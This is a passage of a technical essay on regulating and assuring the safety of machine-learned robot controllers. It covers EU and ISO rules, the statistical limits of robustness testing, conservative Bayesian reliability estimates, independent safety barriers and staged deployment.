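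The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, assessors will have to judge learned safety functions under the Machinery Regulation's existing, more general requirements.

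The 2026 regulation left the two machine-learning categories unchanged and did not define "self-evolving behaviour". It arguably made the dispute more important, because a manufacturer that avoids third-party assessment under the narrow reading might also avoid the new AI requirements. Those requirements will cover AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and for AI in products, this classification depends partly on whether the product needs third-party assessment.

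The regulation also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Software used only for convenience or to improve performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA that moves a heavy arm near people could meet that condition even though nobody installed it as a protective device.

### Performance floors and control of hazards

China's first standards for humanoid robots come into force on 1 April 2027 and set minimum success rates, such as 90% for grasping rigid objects. One of the standards covers platforms for testing robots in simulation.

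A minimum success rate is easy to understand and lets buyers compare robots if the standard fixes the objects, the pass criterion and the number of trials. But it measures capability, so it would not reveal whether a humanoid that grasps 95% of objects also moves with enough force to injure someone. In a lawsuit that Yang and colleagues cite, a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could generate more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

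A common simulation platform would make results easier to compare, since the same controllers can score quite differently in two simulators, as the *SimFoundry* experiments showed. The platform needs checking against physical robots, because its results could all be wrong in the same way.

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) mostly start from hazards. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, requires manufacturers to define a machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them. ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025, applies this approach to industrial robots. A robot that never completes its task could still comply with these rules, as long as its failures can't hurt anyone. The Machinery Regulation takes the same approach, although its coming AI requirements on accuracy and robustness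 will also cover some aspects of performance.

Tests under a performance floor measure whether the robot meets the required success rate, while tests under hazard control check a particular protective measure, for example by timing how quickly the mobile arm stops with its heaviest load. Protective measures must also suit the robot. Cutting power to an industrial robot that stays upright only through active control could make it fall on people nearby, so ISO began work on a separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1.

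## Arguments for and against robustness tests as evidence of readiness

A manufacturer that has spent months on robustness tests will want to base much of its safety case on the results. Whether it can depends on what it is claiming and how much harm a failure would do.

### Two versions of the claim

The disputed claim is that an operator may deploy a controller in the tested conditions once it has passed a broad set of robustness tests. In the strong version, passing is enough without a proof, an independent barrier or a service record. In the weak version, passing justifies more confidence in the controller, but other evidence may still be necessary.

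The strong version has more opponents than open defenders. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concludes that test-driving alone cannot show that autonomous vehicles are safe with respect to deaths and injuries. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rejects benchmark performance as sufficient evidence for any robot. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) comes closer to defending the strong version, accepting that testers may be able to test a complete system sufficiently if they can automate the tests or have good reason to trust the simulator. The CORE-RL acceptance test applies something like the strong version, passing a controller on run counts alone against a failure limit of 5%.

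The weak version has much broader support. Zheng and colleagues call scenario-based testing a primary assurance mechanism, although they deny that a developer can certify reliability once and for all. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important.

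Both versions of the claim refer to "the tested conditions", but a list of those conditions is not enough to define where the claim applies. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats operating conditions as a probability distribution, because how often a situation occurs matters as much as whether it can occur. In its example, 14% of a car's driving situations are adverse in winter and 9% in summer. If the car fails once in 1,000 adverse situations and once in 100,000 others, it fails about 50% more often in winter, even though every kind of situation it meets in winter also occurs in summer.

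### What tests have in their favour

A test of the finished robot includes parts that no proof covers. Suppose an engineer has proved that a robot brakes in time if its distance readings are at most 50 milliseconds old, but the camera link sometimes delays them by 120 milliseconds. Each part may meet its own specification, yet the robot can brake too late. A physical trial can reveal this even if nobody suspected the link.

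The argument that robustness tests cover the whole system is much weaker for the benchmarks that most developers use, which run a controller in simulation without the real cameras, motors or delays. The LeoRover left its real track in nearly half of the comparisons where simulation had shown no failure.

For a large VLA, tests are often the only evidence about the controller itself, since current tools can't verify it. That is a good reason to test thoroughly, but it doesn't make the results sufficient. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) criticized similar reasoning in aviation, where regulators required extremely low failure probabilities for software, accepted that nobody could demonstrate them, and certified the software by other, inadequate means. If the evidence is too weak for a particular use, the manufacturer can choose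 a less demanding one, add protection or wait.

Shared tests let buyers compare manufacturers, provided the tests record the right outcomes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates runs into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. Suppose that in 100 runs one robot has 90 safe successes, 6 unsafe successes and 4 safe failures, while another has 88 safe successes and 12 safe failures. The first completes more tasks (96 to 88) and has more safe successes (90 to 88), but most parents would choose the second because none of its runs were unsafe. Even with a sensible scoring rule, a comparison only identifies the best robot on offer, which may not be good enough.

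Finally, delaying deployment to gather better evidence can lead to more deaths. Kalra and Paddock note that 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013 and that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about surgery, where human operators fail fairly often and a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients.

Less testing is also needed when the alternative to the robot is dangerous. If people doing a job by hand suffer one serious injury per 100,000 hours, a robot needs about 300,000 hours without a serious injury to show that it is no worse, which is a tenth of what a limit of one per million hours would require. But the robot has to be compared with what would actually happen without it. If a household has no robot to pick up toys, a parent usually does it, so delaying that robot for two years would put hardly anyone at risk.

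### Test selection, tuning and updates

Critics object that a robustness score depends on the mix of conditions in the test, as the comparison of ABot-M0 and Leap-VLA showed. Weighting the separate results to suit each workplace addresses this well, but it can't account for conditions that nobody thought to test.

Developers can also tune a controller to a known test, by training on it or by choosing the design that scores best. An independent tester can prevent most of this by drawing new scenes after the developer has finalized the controller, and by keeping them secret. But an unready controller can still pass by luck if the developer submits enough versions. If each unready version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The tester therefore needs to count every attempt, or demand stronger results from developers who try often.

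Updates are harder to deal with. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends deciding case by case which tests to repeat after a change. This is reasonable when engineers can trace the effects of a change, for example after replacing a gripper pad. The objection largely stands for retrained controllers, because engineers usually can't trace the effects of retraining. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that there is no limit to how much an unsuccessful fix can increase the failure rate, and that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

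### How rare a failure testing can rule out

The oldest objection is that passing tests can't show the absence of failures. An operator can reply that the robot only has to fail rarely enough, which tests can show. That is true for dropped parts and missed grasps, but tests provide too little evidence about rare and serious failures, a problem software engineers worked out more than thirty years ago.

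Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the only evidence about a controller is that it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only 50%. An observer with no other evidence would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

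In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies together would take 114 years. Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten it enough. They fitted a standard model of how reliability improves as faults are fixed to the failure records of an experimental program. The model implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the goal, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

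According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, the number of miles without a death has to be

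n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required to bound their fatality rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. The 275 million figure holds only if nobody dies during the test and neither the cars nor their operating conditions change. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost that far without a driver, but its software has changed many times.

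Kalra and Paddock's estimate covers only deaths, though people often quote it as if it covered safety in general. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to match the human rate.

For robots, the zero-failure bound gives the following requirements at 95% confidence.

| Limit on dangerous failures | Hours without one | Robot-years | Time for 100 robots running day and night |
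|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 0.34 | 30 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 | 4 months |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 342 | 3.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 | 3,400 years |

Butler and Finelli would class one dangerous failure per million hours as moderate reliability, well short of the "ultrareliability" they thought impossible to measure. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 home robots that each work three hours a day would still have about 11 dangerous failures a year. But to show by testing alone that its robots meet this goal, a company would have to run 100 of them continuously for more than three years without changing their software. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the required total from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

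A thousand simulators running ten times faster than real time could supply the 3 million hours in less than two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the test oracle. An error in the simulated friction of a child's sleeve affects all 3 million hours in the same way, so more runs don't reduce it.

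They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from their work, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much someone is willing to spend.

### Starting from prior evidence

All these calculations assume no prior knowledge of the robot, but a developer usually has some before testing it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge without overstating it. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior, a full probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. Few people can justify one, and when failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine the result. In the conservative version, assessors state only what they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that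 gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is at or below the goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. If nothing fails in n hours, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest only just above p, where an unacceptable controller is hardest to detect. The confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

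θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with a goal 100 times stricter than the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident in advance that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

The next table applies the formula to a robot limited to one dangerous failure per million hours, again with a goal 100 times stricter.

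| Confidence before testing | Clean hours needed | Robot-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 593 |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 340 |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 86 |

The method reduces the testing needed, but even 90% confidence leaves 86 robot-years of it. The saving also depends on being able to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the share of similar systems, developed and verified in the same way, that met their goals. For an observer with no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of success after n successes in n projects as (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successful projects. Here each project would have had to show less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which would take 300 million hours without such a failure, and no maker of learned robot controllers has that record.

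Manufacturers of brakes, interlocks and scanners may have strong prior confidence in their devices, because companies have used large numbers of similar ones for decades. Zhao and colleagues also expect such confidence to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning.

A single failure during the test greatly increases the number of miles required. To show a death rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need about 186 million miles without a death. After one death, the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles, about 21 times as many. The increase is so large because, under the least favourable prior in this case, a safe car would be almost perfect, and a single death is strong evidence against that.

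Two further results are reasons not to treat the method as a shortcut. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied tests whose results may depend on each other. They found that unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, even favourable results eventually lower that confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined records that count failures without distinguishing their types, such as a safety monitor's false alarms and its missed hazards. Even when assessors try to use these records cautiously, their conclusions can still be dangerously optimistic.

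The same approach estimates how much earlier evidence still counts after an update. Suppose a robot has completed the 755,000 clean hours in the last row of the table, and its maker then retrains it. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 206,000 more hours. At 80% confidence, it requires 1.9 million, more than the old version needed. The calculation for the new version relies entirely on the comparison with the old one, so a 20% doubt about that comparison takes a lot of testing to overcome.

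Evidence also loses much of its value when driving conditions change, even if the controller stays the same, though it is still worth keeping. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumed 90% confidence that summer driving was no more dangerous than winter driving. Under that assumption, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones.

### Asking less of the controller

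An independent barrier changes what the controller has to prove. Let λ be the rate at which the controller does something that the barrier has to stop, and q the probability that the barrier fails when needed. If the two are independent, the rate of dangerous failures is

λ × q

A system meets a limit of one failure per million hours if its controller needs stopping less than once per 100 hours and the barrier that stops it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. A tester can be 95% confident of both by showing each with 97.5% confidence. This takes 369 hours in which the controller never needs stopping, and about 36,900 stops without a barrier failure. At ten seconds per stop, the barrier test takes 102 hours on one machine. Testing the whole system directly against the same limit would take 3 million hours without a failure.

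The saving is so large because a barrier acts rarely but takes only seconds to test. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception to their argument. A system that receives one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing to show even the extreme reliability they considered. They found the exception of little use for flight control, where the software has to respond ten times a second, but it applies well to an emergency stop.

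The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the controller and the barrier fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Poor light or a person in an unusual posture might cause errors in both a robot's controller and its person detector. If the barrier fails once in 10,000 uses overall, but once in 100 in situations where the controller errs, dangerous failures are 100 times more frequent than calculated. The staged stops should therefore include situations that are hard for the controller.

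Assessors are also unlikely to credit software barriers with near-perfect reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The example above doesn't require a lower failure rate than that.

### Releasing robots in stages

A company can also collect the missing hours in service, starting with a few closely watched robots and adding more as they accumulate hours without failure. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a formal version of this approach by Bishop and colleagues. At each stage, the operator calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of no failure in the next period and uses it to decide how far to expand. An earlier paper by Salako and Muhammad, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections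 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), derives worst-case predictions of this kind for software in general.

Releasing robots in stages limits the damage from a bad controller. Suppose a home robot really has one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours and works three hours a day. If the company released 20 robots first, it would see a dangerous failure after about 17 days on average, and could then recall the other 19. If it had sold 10,000 robots at once, they would have about 30 dangerous failures a day.

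But a staged release is a poor substitute for evidence gathered beforehand. Suppose an operator with no prior evidence has 1,000 clean hours and wants a 90% chance that each stage will pass without a dangerous failure. By the formula R = t₀/(t₀ + t), each stage can add at most a ninth of the hours already accumulated. Reaching 3 million hours would take 76 stages, and the chance of completing them all without a dangerous failure would be one in 3,000. Better prior evidence improves these odds, so a staged release makes most sense for a robot that the company already has good reason to think is safe.

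Monitoring can shorten the wait if the operator also records near misses, unsafe successes and human corrections. If a robot nearly hits someone 100 times for every time it hurts someone, the operator will find a problem about 100 times sooner by tracking near misses than by waiting for injuries. But the ratio is a guess until somebody measures it, and some injuries happen without warning.

Staged release also makes early users part of the test, and small children can't consent to that as adults can. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini say that accepting a less stringent requirement at the start of a system's life is a political and social decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers shouldn't disguise it by stretching the technical evidence. Kalra and Paddock ask for regulations designed to change as evidence accumulates.

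### A fenced factory arm and a home robot near a child

Suppose one company makes a factory arm and another makes a home robot, and each tests its controller in its own setting for 3,000 hours of physical trials with varied objects, lighting and instructions. Both controllers complete 97% of their tasks and never make a movement that could injure someone within reach. For each controller, the upper bound on the rate of such movements is one per 1,000 hours.

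The factory arm works behind a fence strong enough to contain anything it could throw, and an interlock cuts the power when the gate opens. Workers go in once per eight-hour shift. For them to encounter a powered arm less than once per million hours, the interlock must fail less than once in 125,000 openings, however well the VLA performs. The evidence for that failure rate comes from the interlock's design and reliability record, not from the robustness tests.

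The tests show whether the factory can tolerate the arm's failures, which come to nearly two an hour if it handles a part every minute. Three thousand hours of testing are ample to decide this. The strong version of the claim is therefore correct for this controller, once separate evidence shows that the fence and interlock protect people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* uses a guarded factory sequence to illustrate the lowest level at which it accepts any claim of trustworthiness, and a claim at that level covers only narrow behaviour under physical limits.

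At home, the child is often within the robot's reach, with no barrier like the fence between them. The same 3,000 hours are consistent with up to one dangerous movement per 1,000 hours, or about one a year for a robot that spends three hours a day near the child. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) make a similar contrast in *What “Safe Robot” Means*. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day, which may be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

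"The tested conditions" are also hard to define in a home. No two homes have the same stairs, pets and clutter, and a child who crawled during the trials may be climbing the furniture six months later. Limits on force and speed would reduce the harm from a collision, but some hazards come from the robot's decisions, such as handing a toddler a small battery. The strong version fails for this decision, but the weak version still holds because the trials rule out a controller that endangers someone every week and give the company a reason to continue with supervised trials in homes without children.

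The company could try to recreate the fence by making the robot stand still whenever a separate sensor detects the child nearby. Suppose the sensor leaves the robot moving for 0.1% of the time the child is within reach. If the sensor and the controller fail independently, the bound improves from one dangerous movement per 1,000 hours near the child to one per million, with no further testing of the VLA. But they might fail together if, for example, the child hides under a blanket, because the sensor might not detect the child and the controller might mistake the child for laundry.
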